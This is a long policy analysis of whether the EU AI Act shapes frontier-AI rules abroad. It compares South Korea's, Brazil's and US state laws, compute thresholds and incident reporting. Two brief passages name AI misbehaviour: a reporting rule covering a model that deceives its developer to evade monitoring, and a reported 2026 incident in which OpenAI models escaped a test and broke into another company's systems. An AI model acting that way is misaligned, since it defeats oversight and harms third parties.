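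Foreign companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on some basics, including board oversight and openness about data. The Act may not be the reason, because careful companies are more likely both to have a board committee on AI and to mention the relevant laws. To find out whether the Act made a difference, the foundation would have to track the same companies from before the Act and see what they changed.

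### Products that Europeans received late

Some companies have responded to EU law in the opposite way, by giving Europeans a different product or none.

Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions about it. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from users in the EU that year and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The features reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025.

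Meta went further and wrote an EU exclusion into its licences. In July 2024 it told the news site Axios that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Axios reported that Meta's main concern was how the GDPR affected training with Europeans' data. The terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025. Europeans could still use products that other companies built with the models.

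These cases are not good evidence about the AI Act, because they involve privacy and competition law and all began before the duties for general-purpose models applied. They do show that large developers can treat Europe as a separate market, and that a delay of some months there doesn't stop them from launching elsewhere. They also show how a company can avoid the pressure behind the Brussels effect. Once Meta had decided not to license a model to Europeans, its European sales gave it less reason to make that model comply with EU rules.

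The table compares the practices. "Worldwide" means that the company's published documents do not limit the practice to Europe, which does not prove that the company follows it everywhere.

| Practice | Before the Code? | Changed since? | Worldwide? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes, from September 2023 | More detail, and separate documents for regulators | Yes | Companies' own choice and the Seoul commitments; the laws added detail |
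| Testing for weapons and cyberattack risks | Yes | No clear change that the Code explains | Yes | Companies' own choice |
| Treating manipulation as a severe risk | Not at xAI; OpenAI had dropped it | Added by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Yes, but with little detail at OpenAI and xAI | The Code, most clearly at xAI |
| Planning for theft by insiders | Partly | More explicit at Google and xAI | Yes | The Code and companies' own interests |
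| Assigning responsibility for risks | Weak at most companies | More detail from OpenAI and Google | Partly; OpenAI's Irish board oversees risk for the EU | The Code and California's law |
| Updating model reports | Developers published reports at launch | OpenAI promised a review every six months | OpenAI's promise covers only models under the AI Act | The Code at OpenAI; Anthropic's regular reports are voluntary |
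| Summarising training data | Not in the EU's format | 39 summaries found by August 2026 | Anyone can read them | The AI Act |
| Launching later or withholding a model in the EU | Yes, from 2023 | No clear change that the Code explains | No | Mainly privacy and competition law |

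## Have other countries copied the AI Act?

European AI rules would last longer abroad if other countries wrote them into law (the de jure Brussels effect), because developers can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. South Korea took the general structure of its AI law from the EU, but it took the threshold for its rules on the most powerful models from the United States. Brazil's Senate followed the European text more closely, but its bill is stuck in the other chamber of parliament.

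### What counts as copying

A general resemblance between two AI laws is weak evidence that one country copied the other, because any AI law has to define AI and deal with its risks. A statement by the drafters naming their source is much stronger evidence, whether it appears in an explanatory note, a guideline or a press release.

Shared details are also evidence of copying if the drafters could easily have chosen something else. With compute thresholds, for example, there is no scientific reason to choose 10^25 operations over 10^26, so a government that picks either number has probably looked at a law that already uses it.

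### Where the laws stand

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) separates countries that regulate AI sector by sector from those that have, or are preparing, one law for all sectors, as the EU does. The first group includes the United States (at federal level), China, Britain, Japan, India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. In the second group, South Korea, Vietnam and Peru have laws, while Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico have bills. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, have not followed the EU's approach.

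A country with a general AI law has not necessarily copied the AI Act. Peru passed its law in July 2023, almost a year before the EU adopted the Act, so its legislators could have read only drafts of it.

| Country | Position in 2026 | Compared with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Law in force since 22 January | Stricter rules for listed uses, and duties for models above 10^26 operations; no bans and small fines |
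| Vietnam | Law in force since 1 March | One law for all sectors |
| Brazil | Bill passed the Senate in December 2024; still in the Chamber of Deputies in early November | Risk tiers, bans and large fines; adds payment for training data |
| Chile | Bill passed the Chamber of Deputies; in the Senate in the spring | Greenleaf's example of a legislature that emulates the AI Act |
| Japan | Law of 2025 | Promotes AI through government guidance, without penalties |
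| Canada | Bill expired in January 2025 | Would have been a general law |
| United Kingdom | Policy of 2023 leaves AI to existing regulators | Rejects the EU's method |

The British government wrote in its 2023 policy paper, "We will not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies." Park sees a wider move towards lighter regulation since about 2025, including the EU's own decision to postpone some deadlines.

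### South Korea's rules for sensitive uses

The South Korean government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019, more than a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the idea of legislating did not come from the EU. But the Ministry of Science and ICT, which led the work, consulted experts on the European proposal as soon as it appeared, and members of parliament introduced an AI bill in July 2021. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, was one of those experts and advised against following the EU. Park now concludes that South Korea followed it anyway, in a less strict form. As a critic of the law, Park has some reason to stress its foreign origin, but the ministry's own documents support the conclusion.

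Like the AI Act, the Korean law lists sensitive uses, among them hiring, lending, student assessment, medical devices and energy supply. Companies that provide AI for these uses must manage the risks, explain the results as far as technically possible, arrange human oversight and keep records. The ministry named the AI Act as one of three sources for its guideline on these duties, alongside American and Korean frameworks for managing AI risk. It also said it would revise another guideline, on assessing harm to fundamental rights, to make it compatible with the EU's own template once that is published. That promise is strong evidence of European influence.

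South Korea's ministry and parliament borrowed selectively from the AI Act. Activist groups campaigned for bans like those in the AI Act, but the Korean law has none. The law calls sensitive uses "high-impact", while the EU calls them "high-risk". Park traces "high-impact" to the Canadian bill, which expired on 6 January 2025, eleven days after South Korea's parliament passed its law.

### South Korea's rules for the most powerful models

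Article 32 is the part of the Korean law that matters for frontier developers. It requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. These duties apply only to systems that took at least 10^26 operations to train, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

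The Ministry of Science and ICT explained the first condition in a press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It said officials had considered advances in the technology and foreign trends, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". A note in the same document gives both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26, so the officials knew about the EU's threshold when they chose the American one.

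| | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | 10^26, plus two further conditions |
| First report of an accident | 2 to 15 days, under the Code of Practice | 24 hours, in a draft of August 2026 |
| Final report | Within 60 days of the problem being resolved | 15 days after the first report, in the same draft |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

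Because the thresholds differ, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls outside Article 32 in South Korea. In the spring of 2026, Park wrote that no Korean model had reached 10^26 operations and that only a few American models, such as recent versions of GPT and Grok, probably had. South Korea's frontier rule therefore placed no burden on the country's own developers at the time.

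Sources disagree about whether South Korea's law was modelled on the AI Act. *Korea's New AI Law*, from ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, argues that it was not, partly because the Korean law has no distinct duties for general-purpose AI. For frontier models, ECIPE's reading is better, because even Park, who thinks Seoul copied the EU overall, traces Article 32 to the declarations that governments signed at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul, and partly to a Californian bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. For the sensitive uses, the ministry's statements support Park's view that Seoul copied the EU.

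Korean officials called the frontier duties a world-first legislative step, according to Jie (2026) in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. South Korea may have been the first country to enforce such duties nationally, but the EU's duties had already applied for more than five months.

European ideas could still enter the Korean rules through the guideline on Article 32. The country's AI Safety Institute was responsible for drafting it, and the institute's researchers have studied the EU's Code of Practice closely. 최, 송 and colleagues translated and explained the Code for Korean readers in *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*. They describe the guide as reference material, not official policy, so it shows that the people who write Korea's technical guidance know the Code, but not that they have adopted any of it.

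The Korean rules may also change soon. The ministry began a review of the whole law in March 2026, and in August it was consulting on a binding notice with the reporting deadlines above. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to wait for the review before issuing the notice. The group expects the reviewers to consider whether training compute is still a suitable measure, and whether the duties should apply to models or to the systems that companies build with them.

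### Brazil's stalled bill

The Brazilian Senate passed its AI bill on 10 December 2024, less than six months after the EU adopted the AI Act. According to Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*, the bill sorts AI systems by risk, sets stricter rules for high-risk ones, such as those for medical diagnosis and border control, and prohibits systems with "excessive risk". The bans include technology that exploits people's vulnerabilities, which the AI Act also forbids, and autonomous weapons, which the AI Act doesn't cover because it does not apply to military uses.

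The Senate's text also has a section on general-purpose AI, which sets extra duties for systems that pose "systemic risk", a term probably borrowed from the AI Act. Fines could reach 50 million reais (about $8 million) or 2% of annual revenue, according to FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*, so Brazil's penalties would be a much stronger threat than South Korea's.

On copyright, the senators went further than the EU, which lets rights holders opt out. The Brazilian bill would make companies pay for the copyrighted works they use to train commercial systems. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* reports the technology industry's warning that developers would train their models abroad instead. This Brazilian addition has become the most contentious part of the bill and is helping to delay the parts that resemble European law.

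The Chamber of Deputies was due to vote on the bill on 27 May 2026, but political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar led to repeated delays, according to *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), an update from the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire. In June, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president was waiting for a deal with the Senate. In early November, Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) still described the text as a bill in the Chamber. If the deputies change it significantly, it has to go back to the Senate.

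Brazilian regulators are setting AI rules one sector at a time, much as British regulators do, while parliament debates a European-style law. In February 2026, the country's medical council adopted rules that forbid AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly. The telecoms regulator had already set principles for AI in its own sector.

### Why copying the tiers is not enough

Among laws already in force, South Korea's is the best-documented case of copying. Its drafters named the EU as a source for the rules on uses of AI and the United States as a source for the frontier threshold. Brazil's bill borrows from both parts of the AI Act but is not yet law. One law and one bill are too few to show that governments generally prefer the EU's rules on uses.

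Still, one might have expected Korea to do the opposite. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) listed the rules for systemic-risk models among the parts of the AI Act most likely to spread, because they were stricter than anything elsewhere. Strictness matters to a company that wants one standard for all its markets, but a legislature worried about its own industry can pass milder rules.

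Copying the AI Act's rules on uses of AI does little to reduce severe risks. Those rules apply when a business sells or uses AI for a listed purpose, such as choosing job applicants. Someone who wants a model's help to make a pathogen won't follow them, and neither will a thief who copies a model's weights. Developers can guard against both by testing their models, adding safeguards and securing their servers, but a country could adopt every European rule on high-risk uses without requiring developers to do any of this.

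Duties on frontier developers would also be harder to escape if other countries copied them. A developer that finds the EU's rules too burdensome can leave the EU market. If South Korea, Brazil and a few other large markets imposed the same duties, it would have to leave those markets too, which would rarely be worth the loss. Article 32 of the Korean law adds only a little to this pressure. A fine of $20,000 would not worry a frontier developer, and fines are on hold for at least the first year. The law also provides for orders to suspend a service, which could cost a developer far more.

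### A text without its surroundings

Almada and Radu worry instead that the AI Act could spread and weaken protection in the process. They argue that the EU can legislate only in areas where its member states have given it the power, and protecting fundamental rights is not in itself one of them. Keeping the single market from breaking up into national ones is, so the EU wrote the AI Act as a market law and modelled it on its product safety rules.

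Product-safety law treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a machine that might injure a worker, but less well for fundamental rights, because some violations are hard to measure and others build up from many acts that are each nearly harmless. The Act's requirements are also abstract, so companies and private standards bodies decide much of what the requirements mean in practice.

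Most other countries could write a law directly about rights, since they don't share the EU's constitutional limits. But Almada and Radu expect some to leave the difficult technical choices to the EU because they have few experts. These countries would then copy the Act's gaps along with its text. Almada and Radu think this is less likely than companies spreading the same gaps, but that both could happen.

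The EU also has decades of experience in enforcing product-safety law, and a country can't acquire that experience by translating a statute. South Korea illustrates this with what happened after its law passed. Suppose one company develops a hiring tool, a second resells it and a third uses it to choose between job applicants. Under the AI Act, the developer and the employer have duties that protect the applicants. The Korean law mostly protects "users", and the ministry's guidelines count the employer as the user. The developer and the reseller must therefore protect the employer, but most of the law's protections don't cover the applicants.

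Park thinks this confusion may stem partly from the ministry's background. The part of the ministry in charge of AI grew out of a telecoms regulator, which traditionally protected phone companies' customers. The ministry's guidelines also narrowed the list of sensitive uses so much that, by its own account, few apart from highly automated cars currently qualify. As a result, European influence is much more visible in the text of the Korean law than in its effects on people such as job applicants.

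Brazil's constitution allows only the government to propose new administrative bodies, as Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains, so senators could not create a complete supervision system themselves. The government sent parliament a second bill for that purpose in December 2025.

This objection is weaker for frontier models than for hiring tools. Mass casualties and attacks on power grids are harms to health and safety, which product-safety law was designed to prevent, even if nobody can calculate their likelihood well. But capable institutions matter more for frontier models, because a regulator has to judge whether a developer's tests for weapons risks were good enough. South Korea at least has a safety institute that could do some of this work.

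There is still a good case for partial copying. If South Korea aligns its rights assessment with the European template, a company that sells medical software in both places can do most of the work once. Shared terms also let regulators compare what companies tell them, and a country that begins with a weak version of a duty can strengthen it later without starting a new law. The trade group's comments on the Korean draft show that companies value such alignment. For example, the group suggested that the ministry consider how the EU's and California's laws define a serious incident.

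However, the benefit depends on the terms meaning the same thing in each country. A company that assumed, as a European lawyer might, that "user protection" in South Korea meant protecting the public would prepare the wrong documents. For frontier models, a common definition of a serious incident would probably be more useful than a common list of sensitive uses, because the same model can fail in several countries on the same day.

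### How the copying happens

In Bradford's theory, companies that already follow EU rules ask their own governments to adopt them. South Korea's law has a different history. The country's large internet companies, Naver and Kakao, liked the law's support for industry but worried about its restrictions, and startups complained about the burden. Park attributes the law's European design mainly to the ministry, which wanted a law quickly and hoped to extend its authority to AI, and to activist groups and progressive lawmakers, who wanted strong safeguards. Park opposed them in these debates, so the description of the ministry's motives may be uncharitable.

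A detailed foreign law is especially attractive to a legislature with few specialists because it saves a great deal of work. Almada and Radu had this situation in mind. Eleven of the twenty members of the Korean committee responsible for the country's AI law were former journalists, and only three had a background in science or technology. Broadcasting disputes took up much of the committee's attention.

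The GDPR gives countries that adopt similar rules easier access to European data, but the AI Act offers foreign governments no comparable trade benefit. In South Korea, trade was a reason not to follow the Act. Park reports that Seoul paid careful attention to American technology companies' views, partly because of the alliance with the United States and the risk of a trade dispute. South Korean businesses also wanted continued access to American AI.

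In the lobbying over accident reports, for example, the American-led trade group asked the ministry to give companies more than 24 hours to file a first report, citing the longer deadlines in the AI Act and California's law. In the "California effect", companies lobby for stricter rules at home, but here they cited the EU's rules to persuade another government to relax a stricter proposal. If the ministry agrees, South Korea's rules will become weaker and closer to Europe's.

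The EU also promotes its approach directly. When the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member countries, was negotiating a treaty on AI, the EU authorised the Commission to take part on its behalf. According to Almada and Radu, the Commission's draft instructions were to seek a text fully compatible with the AI Act. They add that this is not a Brussels effect, because the EU was using diplomacy rather than the pull of its market. But it can lead to similar laws. Switzerland, which is not in the EU, planned to draft a bill by the end of 2026 to implement the treaty.

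The Code of Practice may be the EU's best export on frontier AI, because it contains the working detail that the statute lacks. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls it a playbook for future decision-makers and urges the AI Office to publish the lessons of its drafting and share them with AI safety institutes abroad. It acknowledges that experts disagree about whether others will copy the EU's AI rules as they have copied earlier EU rules. A safety institute can use parts of the Code in its guidance without new legislation, so any borrowing is likely to appear first in technical documents like South Korea's guideline on Article 32.

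## Do US state frontier laws come from Brussels?

Most of the companies the EU hopes to influence are American, so it would matter more if American law copied the EU's frontier rules than if South Korean or Brazilian law did. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that resemble the Code of Practice. But their lawmakers seem to have borrowed mainly from one another, an American presidential order and what developers were already doing, and only slightly from the EU.

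California enacted the first such law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after lawmakers agreed to change it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to METR's July 2026 summary, the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later.

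### What the laws require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine sets of frontier rules, including the Code, the three state laws and the Seoul commitments. It lists four duties that appear in all nine: writing a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing a model's dangerous capabilities, and reducing the risks. The rules differ much more in their details.

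| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25, with exceptions in both directions | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for most duties | Same | Same |
| Size of harm | No fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Manipulation | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
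| Framework | Full text to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary | Published, with redactions | Same, in more detail | Same, from 2028 |
| Outside checks | Outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | Developer discloses how far it used them | Same | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

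All three states also require a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Under EU law, the AI Office sees far more than the public does, whereas the state laws rely on publication. They require a large developer to post its framework online and, when it releases a frontier model, to publish a summary of its risk assessments. The developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. Still, people in the EU may learn more from what California makes a developer publish than from anything EU law makes it publish.

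The state laws are also clearer about models that a company keeps to itself. They apply to a developer once it starts training a frontier model, even if it never sells the model. The developer must cover the risks of internal use in its framework and normally send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months. European law is weakest here because its main duties depend on placing a model on the market, so the states can't have copied their stronger rules from the Code.

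The EU goes further than the state laws on cyberattacks as well as manipulation. The state laws count a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. That wording excludes an attack in which a criminal gang directs a model step by step to break into hospital networks, whereas the Code's cyber risk includes it.

The EU and the three states define serious incidents differently in their reporting rules. If thieves copy a model's weights but nobody is hurt, the developer must tell the AI Office within five days. None of the three states requires a report, because they count stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, California requires a report within 15 days and the other two states within 72 hours, even if no harm follows. The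 Code lists no deadline for reporting deception that causes no harm.

Illinois went furthest on outside checks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois audit requirement has no counterpart in California or New York. According to METR, the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. Under the Code, by contrast, outside evaluators test the model itself.

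The fines are small by European standards, at no more than $3 million even for a repeated violation. New York's original version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### Models between the two thresholds

The most important difference may be the compute threshold. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) had passed 10^26 operations and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's threshold of 10^25 covered about six times as many models as the states' threshold of 10^26.

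Such estimates are uncertain because developers usually keep their training compute secret. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's internal data on model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's use of compute (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

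Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the computing power a company must count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. New York and Illinois use the same rule, and the AI Act's threshold is also cumulative.

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total of 9 × 10^25 is nine times the EU's threshold but just below the states' threshold. If the developer later improves the model with another 2 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, and the new version counts as a frontier model under all three states' laws.

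The definition does not mention compute used for a larger model whose answers help to train a smaller, "distilled" one. New York's first version had a separate rule for distilled models, but CSIS reports that lawmakers removed it. A developer could therefore distil a powerful model into a smaller one that stays below the threshold.

Anthropic's figure would mean much less if it left out reinforcement learning. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) reports that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes it. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" still leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10^26.

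If one of Anthropic's models is above SB 53's threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer under that law and needs a framework. But its framework, release reports and incident reports have to cover only the models above the threshold. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. New York's and Illinois's duties also leave out smaller models. The EU's systemic-risk tier normally includes the models that these state laws leave out.

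McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, although McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

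California has a procedure for reconsidering its threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider thresholds in international standards and whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. The legislature would have to pass any change. Agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes in annual reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

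If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, it would match the EU's, but that alone would not prove copying. McCandlish argues that better algorithms now produce more capable models from the same compute, which would be a reason to lower the threshold even without the AI Act. The evidence would be stronger if California officials cited the EU's number, as the South Korean ministry cited the American one.

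### Where the states found their rules

CSIS argues that the similarities between the American and European rules probably don't come from a Brussels effect. It says the two evolved together between 2023 and 2025, as the same people and companies worked on both.

The threshold of 10^26 operations began with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which used it to identify the most powerful models. Most state bills still use that number. CSIS says it was also a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their own frontier rules at about the same time. But European governments were already discussing rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, so the EU was not simply following the US.

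Some of the same experts were also involved in both Europe and the US. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, a much stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and began chairing a working group on the EU's Code shortly afterwards. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, was vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and co-wrote the expert report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and many of the same campaign groups also took part in both places.

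The companies also supplied much of the laws' content. Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework as a recommendation to legislators while the main state bills were under discussion. CSIS observes that the most demanding proposals failed and that the laws that passed were closer to what the industry was already doing.

The reasons California's legislators gave for SB 53 fit this account. In the bill's opening findings, they credit the state's expert working group and the report Newsom had commissioned. They also write that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The findings don't mention the EU or its Code. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project.

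Copying between the states is much easier to prove. California's findings include praise for the state's "remarkable public and private universities" and the hope that AI will help forecast wildfires. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) includes the same praise for New York's universities and the same hope about wildfires. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's list of ten topics for a safety framework in the same order and nearly the same words.

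State politicians also linked these laws to other states' laws and to inaction in Washington. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Hochul had complained that New York's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments addressed this by aligning it with California's law. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on the laws of California and New York. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation.

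California and New York influenced each other. New York's legislature passed its bill three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) says that California's law mirrored New York's bill. New York then rewrote its law to match California's. This looks like Vogel's California effect among legislatures, except that New York weakened its rules to match.

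### The case for European influence

American politicians' silence about the EU proves little, because few of them would win votes by crediting Brussels. The EU had also adopted its duties for systemic-risk models by June 2024, well before any of these states had a frontier law. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, an IAPP opinion article, Fine says that California "once again followed suit", as it had done with privacy after the GDPR. But Fine offers no evidence from the drafting of the bill and devotes most of the article to the differences between the two laws.

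Bommasani's work on both the Code and California's expert report is better evidence. He had already spent months on the Code when the report came out in June 2025, near the end of the Code's drafting. California's legislators relied on the report and cited it in SB 53's findings. CSIS treats such overlaps as an alternative to a Brussels effect, but if an expert carried an idea from the Code to California, the EU would still have influenced the law. The overlap shows that ideas could have passed between the Code and the report, but not in which direction.

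One number could be a trace of this. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident. SB 53 gives them 15 days, the same as the longest deadline in the Code. The Assembly's amendments of 5 September 2025, which enacted the frontier rules, came about two months after the final Code, so the drafters could have read it. But nobody involved has named the Code as the source, and two groups of drafters could easily settle on 15 days independently. New York and Illinois then chose 72 hours. (CSIS gives 15 days as the usual period in Illinois, but the final text of SB 315 says 72 hours.)

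Europe's most plausible contribution is political. By September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all agreed to write safety frameworks for the AI Office, so a Californian law requiring frameworks would mean little extra work for them. By Vogel's reasoning, that gave them less reason to oppose it, which could help explain why SB 53 succeeded a year after SB 1047 failed. But SB 53 was also far milder, and these developers had frameworks before they signed the Code.

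The three state laws lack the Code's most distinctive features, which is evidence against a larger European role. None of them includes the Code's coverage of manipulation, its incident deadlines by type of harm, or its outside testing of models. The states also let developers meet some or all of their duties by following an equivalent federal rule, but not by following a European one. A legislature that had adapted the Code would have had good reason to accept reports already written for EU regulators.

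On this evidence, the state laws are not a de jure Brussels effect, because nobody modelled them on the AI Act as South Korea's ministry modelled its rules for sensitive uses. The EU may still have made the state laws easier to pass, and experts may have brought in some European ideas.

### Learning by experiment

Crum expects regulators to borrow from one another, and bases this on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance". The theory applies when several independent governments face the same problem and broadly agree on their goals, but don't know which rules will work. Their rules may converge over time, or stay different if their circumstances differ.

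Crum places this and the Brussels effect on a spectrum. At one end, everyone recognises the EU as the rule-setter. Further along, the EU is one experimenter among many.

The states have gone through plenty of trial and error. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and no later bill in the CSIS comparison includes that requirement. California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York dropped a similar requirement after strong opposition. Illinois nevertheless passed a yearly audit requirement, and the other states can now see how it works before deciding whether to try again.

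But the theory assumes that governments compare results, and these states had hardly any to compare. Hochul agreed to follow California's model in December 2025, before SB 53 had taken effect. Illinois acted six months after the law took effect, and California's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027. So far, legislators have mostly learned which rules can survive industry lobbying and a governor's veto, rather than which rules make models safer.

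Crum's account could fit the next few years better. By 2029 there should be incident summaries from all three states, the first Illinois audits and several years of enforcement by the AI Office. If California then adopted audits because those in Illinois had exposed broken promises, or the EU shortened its reporting deadlines because 72-hour reports had proved useful, they would be learning in the way Crum describes.

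### One framework for several laws

It would be wasteful for a developer to comply with each of these laws separately, wherever they came from. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends $4 million on a safety framework for its first law. For each further law, it spends $1 million if it extends that framework and $3 million if it builds another. Complying with the EU's rules and those of the three states costs $7 million with one framework and $13 million with four. If the EU repealed its rules, the costs would be $6 million and $10 million, and the company would still choose one framework. The same would be true if California repealed its law instead.

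A shared framework tends to include the strictest version of each duty. It would take its coverage of manipulation from the EU, publication and internal use from the states, 72-hour reporting from New York and Illinois, and the yearly audit from Illinois. The EU's five-day deadline would still apply to stolen weights. The result would be stricter than any one of the laws, although no legislature designed it.

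It is therefore better to ask what would disappear without each law, because asking which one "caused" the framework is misleading. If the EU's rules vanished, a company would still have to publish a framework and assess the risk of biological weapons, because California requires both. But it would no longer be legally required to examine manipulation, pay for outside testing or report a theft of model weights that had harmed no one. Those are the parts of a worldwide framework that most plausibly come from EU law.

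Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations make the influence of EU rules easier to isolate, because the AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to them while the three states' frontier-model duties do not. If a developer tests and secures such a model to the Code's standard, and gives American users the same safeguards as Europeans, it can't be doing so to satisfy SB 53, RAISE or SB 315. It may be following European rules worldwide, or it may have chosen the same standard for its own reasons. The second explanation is hard to rule out for a company like Anthropic, which published a safety framework nearly two years before the Code. A developer that began such work only after signing the Code would be better evidence of a Brussels effect.

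## Can the EU enforce its rules on foreign developers?

The Brussels effect depends on enforcement, because a developer that ignores EU rules in Europe has no European practice to extend to other countries. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had strong powers over developers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based. By early December it had announced using only the mildest of these, a request for information. Lawyers also disagreed about whether the AI Act covers a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems.

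### From a question to a ban

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal compliance talks with developers and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

Suppose the talks with the San Francisco company from the earlier example go badly. The company has released its new model, and the AI Office doubts that the testing was as thorough as the company claims.

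Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from a company. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. The company also risks a fine for false, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

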